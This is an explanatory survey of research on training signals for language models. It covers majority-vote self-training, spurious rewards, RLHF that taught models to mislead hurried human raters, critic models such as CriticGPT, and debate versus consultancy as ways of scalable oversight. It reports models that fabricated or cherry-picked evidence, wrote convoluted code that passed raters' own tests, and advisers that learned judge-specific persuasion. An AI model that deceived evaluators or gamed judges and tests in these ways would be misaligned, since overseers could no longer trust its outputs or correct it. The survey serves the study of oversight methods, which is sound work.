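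Shafayat and colleagues tried three ways to avoid the collapse:

- They stopped early, using true answers for 1% of DAPO to find the peak. Accuracy on all the test sets peaked at about the same step, so a small labelled sample was enough.
- They took all the votes from the starting model and kept those labels fixed. Training became much more stable and reached similar accuracy. As with labels from a weaker model, the number of wrong labels could no longer grow.
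- They trained on the easiest third of DAPO. Accuracy kept improving over three passes and reached about the level of training with true answers on the whole set. Choosing the questions with the most lopsided votes worked too, and this requires no answer key.

The success of fixed labels seems to conflict with Zuo and colleagues' explanation, which credits much of their gain to labels that improve as the model does. But Zuo and colleagues tested on the questions they trained on, where better labels help directly, while Shafayat and colleagues tested on new questions.

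### Random, format-only and incorrect rewards

The experiments so far compare a trained model with the same model before training, or with one trained on true answers. Neither comparison shows how much of the gain came from the votes. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this by replacing the reward with progressively worse ones and leaving the rest of the training unchanged. Their main model was again Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

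| Reward | What earned a 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | The correct answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The starting model's commonest answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | The commonest answer, only on questions where it was wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin flip for each solution | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer inside the required box | 13.8 |

The third row is a particular problem for majority voting. Shao and colleagues built the incorrect reward by taking the majority votes and keeping only the wrong ones. Training on those labels alone improved the model nearly as much as training on all the majority votes.

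Other model families responded differently. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, from Alibaba, improved with every reward except the random one. OLMo models, from the Allen Institute for AI, improved significantly only with true answers. With spurious rewards, OLMo and Meta's Llama models changed little or got worse.

Shao and colleagues also tested Zuo and colleagues' released code on ten models. The Qwen models improved a lot, and most of the others did not improve at all. This conflicts with the 15-point gain on MATH-500 that Zuo and colleagues report for Llama 3.1 8B. Shao and colleagues did little tuning for each model, and the method is sensitive to its settings. The two groups must also have tested Llama 3.1 8B differently, since it scored 48.6% before training in one study and 36.8% in the other. It is therefore unclear whether majority voting reliably helps Llama models.

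### Why noise raised the scores

Shao and colleagues found part of the explanation in how Qwen2.5-Math writes. Before training, 65% of its solutions contained Python code, which it could not run, so it predicted the output. These solutions were right far more often than those in ordinary prose. To test whether code itself helped, the researchers made each model begin its answer with a statement that it would use Python.

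| Model | Solutions with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without | Change when forced to start with Python, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% | +15.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% | +24.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% | −19.4 |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% | −2.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% | – | 36.8% | −21.6 |

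Training with any of the spurious rewards raised the share of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's solutions that used code to about 90% or more. On average across the rewards, 58.3% of the model's gain came from questions where it switched from prose to code. When Shao and colleagues withheld the format reward from any solution containing the word "python", the gain disappeared. Under the same rule, the incorrect reward still produced a gain on MATH-500, so code cannot fully explain the improvement.

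Another possibility is that the model learned to finish its answers. Shao and colleagues mention less repetition as a second habit that training easily brings out, and figures from Zuo and colleagues fit this. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 25.9% on the easiest MATH-500 problems and 36.3% on those of middle difficulty, so something besides the mathematics was probably lowering its scores. Its solutions to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, against a limit of 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens, and accuracy on those problems was 71.2%.

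It is less obvious how a coin flip could encourage either habit. With random rewards, the advantage of any solution is zero on average, so upward and downward pushes should cancel. Shao and colleagues argue that GRPO's *clipping* upsets the balance. GRPO usually takes several small steps on each batch of solutions. It tracks the ratio $\rho$ between a token's current probability and its probability when the model wrote the solution, and maximises

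$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big),$$

where $A$ is the advantage and $\epsilon$ is 0.2. Once $\rho$ exceeds 1.2, a positive advantage has no further effect, but a negative one still pushes the token down. Below 0.8, only upward pushes remain.

For a token that starts with a probability of 0.02, the upper limit is 0.024, which it can easily cross. For one that starts at 0.85, the limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach. The downward bias therefore often affects rare tokens but never common ones. On this account, random rewards make the model do more of what it already tends to do. For Qwen2.5-Math, that was writing code, which was an effective approach. When Shao and colleagues removed the clipping, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, although some runs improved by chance.

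A rival explanation is that Qwen2.5's pretraining data included the test questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found signs of contamination in several popular benchmarks. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Nathan Lambert, a co-author of *Spurious Rewards*, suspected in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* (2025) that Qwen had been trained on copies of the questions with different numbers.

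Contamination and clipping can both be part of the explanation. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that spurious rewards switch the model from general reasoning to retrieving stored answers. This would also explain why a model that had memorised the benchmark scored poorly on it at first.

Neither account explains all the results. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes the model's entropy, and Gupta and Joshi describe evidence that the clipping bias is too small to carry a learning signal and that some models outside the Qwen family also improve. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model on strings of random tokens, preceded by an instruction to solve the maths problem and show its reasoning, with rewards set by coin flips. The model's accuracy on real held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%,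 and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern. The training prompts contained no actual problems, so there were no answers to memorise from them. The outcome was very different when the model received the random tokens without the instruction. The model could evidently do much of the mathematics already, and training brought out a way of answering that used this ability.

### Controls for a flawed reference signal

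A rise in accuracy under a flawed reference signal therefore doesn't show that the signal carried information about which answers were right. The early gains in Shafayat and colleagues' study are open to this doubt because they all come from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The collapse is firmer evidence, since bringing out an ability the model already had would not explain a fall in accuracy.

The most direct control is a second run with random rewards and everything else the same. This run is a better baseline than the untrained model for calculating the performance gap recovered. In the *Spurious Rewards* experiment, majority voting recovered $27.1/29.1$, or 93%, of the gain from true answers when measured from the untrained model, but $(27.1-21.4)/(29.1-21.4)$, or 74%, when measured from the random run. The incorrect reward still recovered 35% when measured from the random run, so this control may not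 remove every gain unrelated to correct labels. These percentages also depend on differences of a few points, which could change in another run.

The random-reward run needs enough training time, because stopping it too soon would understate its gain and make the real signal look better by comparison. In Shao and colleagues' tests, rewarding answers at random, with probabilities from 0.1% to 70%, always raised accuracy by 15 to 20 points, but at different speeds.

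Repeating the experiment on several model families tests whether the result is specific to one model. It also helps detect reward hacking. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B resisted hacking even after the experimenters primed it, unlike Qwen models of similar size, so testing only one family can make a reward look safer than it is. The ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends using both diverse models and spurious-reward baselines.

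Testing on questions published after a model's training data ended controls for memorisation. Shao and colleagues had one such test, AIME 2025. Rewards based on true answers had a clear advantage there, while the other rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. On AIME 2024, random and incorrect rewards had each added 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for true answers. New questions cannot replace the run with random rewards, however, because a model that has only learned to finish its answers will do better on them too.

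## Human raters with little time, alone and with a trained critic

Unlike a majority vote, RLHF relies on outside judges, people who may know things the model doesn't but often have only minutes to check an answer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well such people could spot a model's mistakes before and after the model was trained with RLHF.

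### The tasks, the raters and the reward

The first task was reading comprehension, with questions from QuALITY, a dataset of passages that average about 5,000 tokens, or some 3,700 words. Wen and colleagues kept two options for each question, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. The second task was to write Python programs for problems from APPS, a programming benchmark. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the official tests, which average 34 per problem.

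For the reading task, Wen and colleagues hired 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage, but didn't have time to read it all. For the programming task, ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes per program and could run it on tests they wrote. All the raters earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

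These raters did not supply the reward. As is usual in RLHF, a cheaper substitute did. There were three training runs, each with its own substitute:

- In one reading run, the reward model had learned from people's verdicts on answers with arguments. The verdicts came from an earlier study that set no time limit.
- In the other reading run, the reward model had learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies.
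- In the programming run, any program that passed the two easiest official tests earned a reward of 1. The raters in a pilot had relied on a few simple tests of their own, and this reward agreed with raters' verdicts (a correlation of 0.59) almost as well as they agreed with each other (0.63).

The policies were a Llama 2 model for reading and a DeepSeek-Coder model for programming, each with 7 billion parameters.

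### More approval, but no more correct answers

Human approval, the share of outputs that the raters judged correct, rose in all three runs, but correctness barely changed.

| | Reading, earlier verdicts | Reading, Chatbot Arena | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval, in points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
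| Wrong outputs accepted (false positives) | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues calculated the false-positive rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise does not come from a change in which questions it failed.

When half of a model's answers are correct, $t-f$ equals 1 minus twice the share of wrong verdicts. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) re-examined the study and put accuracy in the Chatbot Arena run at about 52% before training and 50% after. So $t-f$ fell from about 0.18 to 0.04, and the raters' verdicts after training carried almost no information about which answers were right. If accuracy in the other reading run was also near 50%, $t-f$ there fell from about 0.14 to −0.17. The raters would then have accepted wrong answers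 more often than correct ones, and further training on their verdicts would have made the model worse.

The raters were as careful after RLHF as before. They used their full three minutes on the reading questions both times, and on programs they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests afterward. Depending on the run, 71% to 90% of them made more errors after RLHF, so a few gullible people cannot explain the result. When Wen and colleagues trained the same models with ground truth as the reward, correctness improved and false positives rose much less, which suggests that the flawed rewards caused the extra errors.

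After RLHF, the models made up or cherry-picked more convincing evidence, argued more consistently for wrong answers, hid gaps in their causal reasoning, and wrote tangled programs that passed the raters' own tests. In one case, the pre-RLHF program passed 58.1% of the official tests, and a rater found its error by reading the code. The post-RLHF program passed only 32.6%, but its control flow was so complex that the rater resorted to writing three tests, all of which the program passed.

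### The dispute over the reading task

Chandna and colleagues inspected the code and found serious faults in the reading runs. The reward models received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but not the passage, so they could not check which answer was right. The policy received only about the first 480 tokens of each passage. When they gave GPT-4o the full and shortened passages, it classified 86% to 88% of the questions as no longer answerable. In their re-run of the original setup, the policy learned to pick the same letter about 98% of the time. Choosing the right answer could not raise its reward, so training could improve only the argument.

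They then repeated the Chatbot Arena run with a newer policy, Llama 3.1, which they let reason before answering, and gave both the policy and the reward model the full passages. This time accuracy rose with the reward, from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer policy but cut and withheld the passages as before, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose.

*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original authors. They point out that many developers with smaller computing budgets also have to truncate long texts. They explain that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate a person with no time to check it. Chandna and colleagues object that the judges in the earlier work had other ways to check an argument, and that the original paper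 never mentions these choices.

The reading runs still show that arguments shaped by a reward model without the passage can mislead people who have the passage but little time. The runs are poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF produces such arguments, because a developer would normally give both models the passage.

The programming run is more convincing, because passing two easy tests is some evidence that a program works. It had similar but milder faults. The training code cut off about a third of the prompts and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that people found hard to read. In the LessWrong version, Chandna and colleagues write that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. They retrained only in the Chatbot Arena setting and did not repeat the tests with human raters.

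Neither study shows what raters with more time, expertise or help would have done. Wen and colleagues set a single time limit for each task and did not compare more and less capable raters. The answer key for the reading questions came from three to five people working without a time limit, so better-resourced people can evidently answer them. But those people had not first read a model's argument for the wrong answer. The raters in the experiment also gave only a verdict and a level of confidence, and more detailed feedback might have been more reliable.

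### Deferring to a model that is usually right

A model that was never trained to persuade can still mislead overseers who expect it to be right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people who knew that a model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". The model answered questions about law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language, that most participants could not answer unaided. The researchers chose the questions so that the model was right on exactly three-quarters of them.

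In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions. They made a guess, questioned GPT-3.5 freely and then revised their answer, which took about seven minutes per question. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have reached 75% by accepting every answer the model gave when asked directly. They moved towards the model's answer even when it was wrong, though about half as far as when it was right.

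These figures give a rough estimate of how the verdicts would work as a reward. Participants gave the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model was wrong, so they failed to reject its wrong answers about 62% of the time. To reach 71% overall, they must have agreed with its correct answers about 82% of the time, which makes $t-f$ about 0.2. The verdicts were therefore more useful as a reward than their accuracy suggests, since accepting every answer would have been more accurate but would have given a $t-f$ of zero.

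Much of this advantage depended on the model's inconsistency. In 20 of the 72 cases, GPT-3.5 produced arguments for the correct answer during the conversation, although it had given the wrong one when asked directly. In another 40, participants drew out contradictions, pieced the answer together from several replies, or did both. Wen and colleagues found that RLHF made their model's arguments for wrong answers more consistent, so training could remove the contradictions that these participants relied on.

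Half of the participants also read an argument for each option before the conversation, in effect a one-turn debate. They were more accurate than the others on questions the model had got wrong. Over all the questions, they scored 73% and the others 69%, but the difference was not significant.

The second study gave people more time and access to other sources. Each of 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. For every wrong answer, domain experts had confirmed that at least one point on the list was likely to help.

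The lists made no significant difference to accuracy, which was 73% with them and 74% without. Participants were again close to the 75% they would have scored by accepting every answer. In the first wave, participants with the lists did slightly worse. In both groups, online research made people more confident in the model's answers, even when the answers were wrong.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had done better than either did alone. They concluded that these people probably succeeded partly because they knew things the model did not. This advantage will shrink as models learn more.

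When raters defer to the model, their labels mostly repeat its answers, including the wrong ones. Training on these labels can reinforce the model's mistakes, as training on its majority vote can. Keeping only the labels that raters were sure of would not solve this, because their confidence also rose on wrong answers. Both studies used people without specialist knowledge. Neither trained a model on their verdicts, so the effect on a policy is an inference.

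### Training a critic on planted bugs

A model could also help raters by looking for the errors they miss. The rater then only has to check a stated fault, which is usually easier than finding it. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned OpenAI models to write critiques by imitating human examples. People who read these critiques found about 50% more flaws in summaries than people who worked alone. In summaries that other people had written to mislead, readers with critiques found the planted flaw 50% more often.

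Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, even though their own summaries were harder to criticise. However, Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign that the models' critiques were catching up with their ability to tell good answers from bad. The models probably recognised some flaws that they didn't mention in their critiques.

Two years later, OpenAI applied the idea to programming. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that comments on code. They used reinforcement learning, so the critic needed a reference signal of its own, and most of it came from bugs that people had planted:

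1. A contractor edited code written by ChatGPT to insert a subtle bug, then described the bug as if they had found it in a code review. The contractor also checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts.
2. The contractor compared three model-written critiques of the altered code with that description and rated them all.
3. A reward model learned to predict these ratings and supplied the critic's reward.

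Planting the bug gave the rater something definite to look for. Without a known bug, contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better, and critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse.

After training, CriticGPT could also search over 28 candidate critiques for each piece of code. The search balanced the reward model's score against the number of faults listed. The researchers could make the critic more thorough or more cautious by changing that balance.

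### Real and invented faults

McAleese and colleagues report that both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than contractors who spent a median of 50 minutes on each review. The contractors came from the pool OpenAI used for training ChatGPT and had a median of five years' Python experience. In the 10% of cases where a separate bug detector was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time.

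Raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs. On natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made by itself, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time. Without the search step, CriticGPT could be less thorough than ChatGPT on natural bugs, because it had learned to ignore kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs.

The critics also invented bugs and complained about trivial ones much more often than people did. CriticGPT did so less often than ChatGPT, but McAleese and colleagues still considered its rate quite high. Longer critiques were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one.

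Pairing a contractor with CriticGPT reduced this problem. The contractor received the critique as a draft, often deleted comments and rarely added any. These teams wrote more thorough critiques than people working alone, and raters preferred the teams' critiques 60% of the time. The teams were about as thorough as CriticGPT alone and made fewer false claims than it did, but more than people working alone.

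McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless", most of it unrelated to code. When the critic reported a problem, a second rater read the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases agreed that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings 6% of the time. This comparison may overstate the critic's benefit, because the critique could sway the second rater and because the 24% applies only to answers the critic had already flagged.

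These figures come from models current in 2022 or 2024, on short summaries and mostly short pieces of code, so they are a poor guide to what a critic could find now. Recchia and colleagues' study provides more recent evidence on assisted raters, but its lists of points to check came from GPT-4 without any training as a critic.

### From finding errors to training a better policy

A critic can help a rater find more errors without making the rater's verdicts a better reward. Suppose a rater working alone accepts 90% of correct programs and 50% of faulty ones. With a critic, the rater accepts only 20% of faulty programs, but also only 60% of correct ones, because the critic reports bugs that don't exist. The difference between the two acceptance rates, $t-f$, is 0.4 in both cases.

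Most of McAleese and colleagues' tests could not detect this problem because all the code in them had known bugs. In one experiment that did compare verdicts with ground truth, contractors saw two solutions to a difficult competition problem, one that passed the official tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running the code. Critiques did not help them significantly. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the bugs were too hard for the critic, since they had sampled ChatGPT many times to get correct solutions but had not given the critic a similar amount of computation.

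Experiments therefore support the claim that critiques help people find errors in summaries and ordinary code, but the result on competition problems was negative. McAleese and colleagues assumed, without testing it, that training on the assisted verdicts produces a better policy. They write that the ideal test would compare policies from two RLHF runs, one with critiques for the raters and one without, but that this was too expensive.

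They also say the assumption might fail because a critic can remove some human biases but introduce new, consistent ones. For example, if the critic stays fixed, the policy could learn to make the kinds of error the critic misses.

By 2026, experiments by Ye and Benton and by Kenton and colleagues had used written criticism to help train policies, but with models in place of human raters. A model judge does not run out of time as a person does, and it may be misled by different arguments than a person would be, so these experiments do not show whether a critic would make hurried human raters a better source of reward.

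## Consultancy, where one adviser argues unopposed

In consultancy, one adviser argues for an answer before a judge, with no critic to respond. Researchers mostly use it as a baseline for debate because it resembles ordinary training, in which a policy earns reward for any answer that convinces its judge. How debate compares with consultancy depends on who picks the adviser's answer.

### Three different baselines

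Three arrangements can serve as the consultancy baseline:

- In *assigned consultancy*, the experimenters tell the adviser which of two answers to defend, and half the time they give it the wrong one.
- In *open consultancy*, the adviser picks an answer and defends it.
- With the *bare answer*, the judge sees what the model answered but no argument written to persuade. This is ordinary RLAIF, although many policies write out their reasoning, which brings it close to open consultancy.

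To see why the choice matters, suppose a model answers 80% of a set of two-option questions correctly. A judge who reads the model's argument accepts 85% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones. Without the argument, the judge accepts 70% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones. In a debate, the judge sides with the correct answer 75% of the time, whichever player defends it.

| Set-up | Answers that are correct | Correct answers accepted ($t$) | Wrong answers accepted ($f$) | Verdicts that are right | $t-f$ |
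|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned consultancy | 50% | 85% | 60% | 62.5% | 0.25 |
| Open consultancy | 80% | 85% | 60% | 76% | 0.25 |
| Bare answer | 80% | 70% | 50% | 66% | 0.20 |
| Debate | 80% | 75% | 25% | 75% | 0.50 |
| Accepting every answer | 80% | 100% | 100% | 80% | 0 |

Debate is 12.5 points more accurate than assigned consultancy and one point less accurate than open consultancy, although the judge responds to the adviser's arguments in the same way in both forms of consultancy. A judge who accepts every answer without reading it is more accurate than all three.

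Debate does much better than all the others on $t-f$, which matters more for training. Assigned consultancy measures $t-f$ directly because half its answers are correct, while results from open consultancy also depend on the model's own accuracy. But in assigned consultancy, the experimenters supply the wrong answers. A policy in training makes its own mistakes, often on hard questions, and a judge may accept those more readily.

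### Roger's objection to assigned sides

Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, argued that researchers should compare debate with open consultancy because open consultancy is usually a better way to use an untrusted adviser, one that knows more than the judge and may try to deceive it. Training rewards the adviser according to the judge's confidence in the answer the adviser chose. If the best argument for the right answer is more convincing than the best argument for the wrong one, the adviser gets the most reward by choosing the right answer. After training, the developer takes the adviser's choice as final. Roger adds that ordinary RLHF is almost the same, except that the reward model also rewards other qualities and may have learned some of the true answers.

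On this view, open consultancy can outperform debate when the judge is erratic. Suppose the argument for the right answer is on average 0.2 points more convincing than the argument for the wrong one, but each argument's score varies at random with a standard deviation of 1. The right side then wins only about 56% of debates. An adviser that can't predict the random part still does best by always choosing the right answer. Roger acknowledges that the example unrealistically assumes arguments are just as convincing side by side as alone.

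An open adviser can also work through a long calculation before it chooses an answer. A player with an assigned side has less reason to do so, because half the time the calculation will support its opponent.

Akbir Khan replied that nothing guarantees the truth will be more convincing when only one side speaks. He could write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a non-expert might accept either one on its own. In a debate, the judge has to choose between them. If wrong answers are more convincing, open consultancy trains the adviser to give them.

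Julian Michael defended assigning sides as a way to measure what supervision adds. If a judge knows that an adviser is right 90% of the time, the judge can score 90% by deferring to it, without supervising anything. Assigning sides starts every method at 50%, which makes the effect of supervision easier to see. Michael also pointed out that debaters can choose their answers too, so open consultancy should be compared with an open form of debate. Roger accepted that assigned consultancy makes sense as a baseline for researchers trying to get debate to work.

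He put a 70% probability on open consultancy beating both assigned consultancy and debate on a standard reading task if the adviser was trained with reinforcement learning. The experiments below do not test this, because none trained an adviser to choose its own side.

### Judges who cannot read the story

Early experiments created a knowledge gap between judge and adviser by letting the advisers or debaters read a whole story while the judge saw only the passages they quoted. A program checked that the quotations were real. The stories came from QuALITY, the reading-comprehension dataset that Wen and colleagues later gave to their hurried raters.

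Parrish and co-authors tried one-turn and two-turn debates on these questions in 2022, with people in all the roles, and found no significant benefit. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues used longer, more flexible debates in which the judge could take part, and introduced assigned consultancy as the baseline. Michael says in a 2024 talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, that they hired half of New York University's debate team, and that judges were significantly more accurate and better calibrated with debate than with consultancy. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate no longer helped.

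*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) points to one reason for the difference. Many of the judges' errors in the 2023 consultancies arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. An opponent who has read the same story can quote the missing passage.

The judges in that study began with no strong opinion about the story, and Michael and colleagues warn that debate might work less well on people with firm views. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) accounts for judges' prior beliefs, so a judge who already knew the answer does not count as a success for debate. Human judges changed wrong beliefs after a debate, but weaker AI judges did not. People who were less confident at the start benefited more. Michael and colleagues also expected some questions to end in stalemate, with both debaters making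 arguments too complex for the judge to follow. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines where such debate stops working.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, replaced the human players with language models. They made the models more persuasive without further training, for example by best-of-N sampling with a judge's approval as the score, which requires no answer key. They tested the results on judges they had not used for selection. With the most persuasive debaters, human judges reached 88% accuracy. Judges became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning, whereas in consultancy more persuasive advisers made the model judge less accurate.

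That contrast is weaker than it looks, because the GPT-4-Turbo judge agreed with the strongest advisers over 90% of the time. When half the advisers are defending wrong answers, a judge that agrees 90% of the time can be right at most 60% of the time. Some of debate's advantage therefore came from the judge's tendency to agree with a lone adviser, since in a debate it had to reject one side.

### When the adviser chooses its own answer

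Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate and both kinds of consultancy on a wider range of tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Google DeepMind ran the study two years before its debate training run. The study used 128 questions from each of nine datasets. In three datasets, an article was hidden from the judge. In five, the judge and the advisers had the same information, and the questions covered mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge. The last dataset added images that everyone could see. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the adviser and the debaters, and the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models. The study prompted the models without training them.

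Judges were more accurate with debate than with assigned consultancy on all types of task. To find out what would happen if the adviser chose which answer to defend, Kenton and colleagues reused the consultancies in which the assigned answer matched the one the model gave when asked directly. These answers were correct on 88% of questions with a hidden article, 84% of text questions without one, and 71% of questions with images. For *open debate*, they reused the existing debates and labelled the player defending the model's own answer the protagonist.

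Judges did slightly better with open consultancy than with open debate when the model's answer was right, but much worse when it was wrong. Kenton and colleagues report that an unopposed adviser was about equally convincing whether its chosen answer was right or wrong. So $t$ and $f$ were close, as they are for the judge in the example who accepts everything.

The verdicts were still fairly accurate, because the adviser was usually right. On tasks with a hidden article, judges were more accurate with open consultancy than with open debate. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well with both, and the weaker judges did better with open consultancy. Kenton and colleagues at first reported lower figures for open consultancy because their code used the judge's model instead of the adviser's to pick the answer. They found the mistake after Roger questioned the results.

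A user who only wants the answer could therefore prefer open consultancy, or accept the stronger model's answer directly. As a source of reward, open consultancy would mostly reinforce whatever answers the model already tended to give. Open debate is somewhat less accurate when the model's answer is correct, but its verdicts better distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

When the adviser defended the right answer, judges were about equally accurate whether the adviser had chosen that answer or been assigned it. But they accepted wrong answers more often when the adviser had chosen them, probably because models choose wrong answers on harder questions. Assigned consultancy therefore understates how dangerous an unopposed adviser would be in training.

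These advisers had never been trained to persuade this judge, so the result does not show whether such training would lead them towards the truth, which was Roger's question. Their RLHF had also rewarded honesty, which may have made them worse at defending falsehoods.

### Training advisers and debaters

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained their players. Radhakrishnan (2023) had earlier trained debaters without a significant gain in judge accuracy. Arnesen and colleagues again used stories hidden from the judge, and chose the harder QuALITY questions. One side defended the correct answer and the other defended the most tempting wrong one. In a debate, both players wrote an opening speech without seeing the other's, then a second speech after reading both openings. The judge chose a winner and gave its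 confidence.

Arnesen and colleagues first had to improve their judge, GPT-4-Turbo. Before any training, it agreed with a lone adviser 72% of the time, although the adviser was right only half the time, and it was overconfident when asked for a probability. They fine-tuned it on human verdicts from the two earlier studies and measured its confidence from the probabilities it gave to each debater's name. The judge became more accurate and better calibrated in both debate and consultancy, and they then kept its weights fixed.

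The players were copies of Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, with a context window long enough for a whole story. They began by imitating transcripts of human and GPT-4 debaters. Then came a variant of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that trains on pairs of outputs without running a full reinforcement learning loop:

1. The player writes two alternative opening speeches for the same side of the same question.
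2. After each opening, the conversation continues, and the player writes two alternative second speeches. This gives four possible endings.
3. The judge reads all four. The reward for a speech is the judge's average confidence in the player's side over the endings that follow from it.
4. The player trains on the three resulting pairs, one of openings and two of second speeches.

Standard DPO records only which speech in a pair was better. Arnesen and colleagues also used the size of the difference. If the two speeches earn rewards $r_0$ and $r_1$, the player should prefer the first with probability

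$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma(r_0-r_1)}},$$

where $\gamma$ was 7 for debate and 10 for consultancy. For example, if one debate speech leaves the judge 70% confident and the other 50%, $P$ is about 0.80. The model reaches this target when training has made the first speech about 16 times as likely relative to the second as it was in the reference model. Standard DPO would treat the first speech as simply better and keep pushing the two apart. In head-to-head debates, models trained with the new version beat models trained with standard DPO.

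Arnesen and colleagues ran two rounds of this, each adding 7,512 pairs from 1,252 questions. They used the judge's confidence as the reference signal throughout and did not reward any player for being right. They tested checkpoints from the final round on 433 other questions.

Training raised the debater's win rate against other checkpoints from 31% to 67%, and the lone adviser went from convincing the judge 36% of the time to about half the time. But judge accuracy rose only in debate, by 4 percentage points, and showed no clear trend in consultancy.

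The judge's accuracy in consultancy averaged 68%. If it was 68% both before and after training, then the share of correct answers that the judge accepted ($t$) rose from 54% to 68%, and the share of wrong answers it accepted ($f$) nearly doubled, from 18% to 32%. In that case, training made the adviser more persuasive by the same amount whether or not it was right, and $t-f$ stayed at 0.36.

The debater and the adviser also won in different ways. After training, the debater quoted 96% more words from the story. The adviser quoted 70% fewer, though that change was barely significant, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech repeated its first. To check whether these habits worked on other judges, Arnesen and colleagues showed the speeches to an ordinary GPT-4o. Win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98 for the debaters and 0.51 for the advisers. Some of what the advisers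 had learned was therefore specific to the judge that rewarded them, as one would expect from judge hacking.

### How much an opponent adds

In a debate, unlike with a lone adviser, the judge hears a case for each answer, sees the two cases together, and reads each player's reply to the other. Arnesen and colleagues separated these differences with two new baselines, which used the same trained adviser.

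| Set-up | What the judge sees | Average judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | The case for one answer | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | The case for each answer, in separate conversations, with the verdicts averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both cases together, written without sight of each other | 75% |
| Debate | Both cases together, with a chance to reply | 77% |

Averaging helps a judge that is too easily convinced. Suppose it is 80% confident in the right answer after hearing the case for it, and 65% confident in the wrong answer after hearing the case for that one. If it judges each case alone, it accepts both and is right half the time. Its average confidence in the right answer is $(0.80+0.35)/2$, or 57.5%, so with averaging it chooses correctly.

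Seven of the nine points between single consultancy and debate therefore came from hearing both sides. The other two could have come from the debaters' replies to each other, or from something else, such as their greater use of quotations. Judges were as accurate after one-turn debates, in which nobody could reply, as after two-turn debates. Arnesen and colleagues conclude that refutation did not yet play a clear role, although it is central to the original argument for debate.

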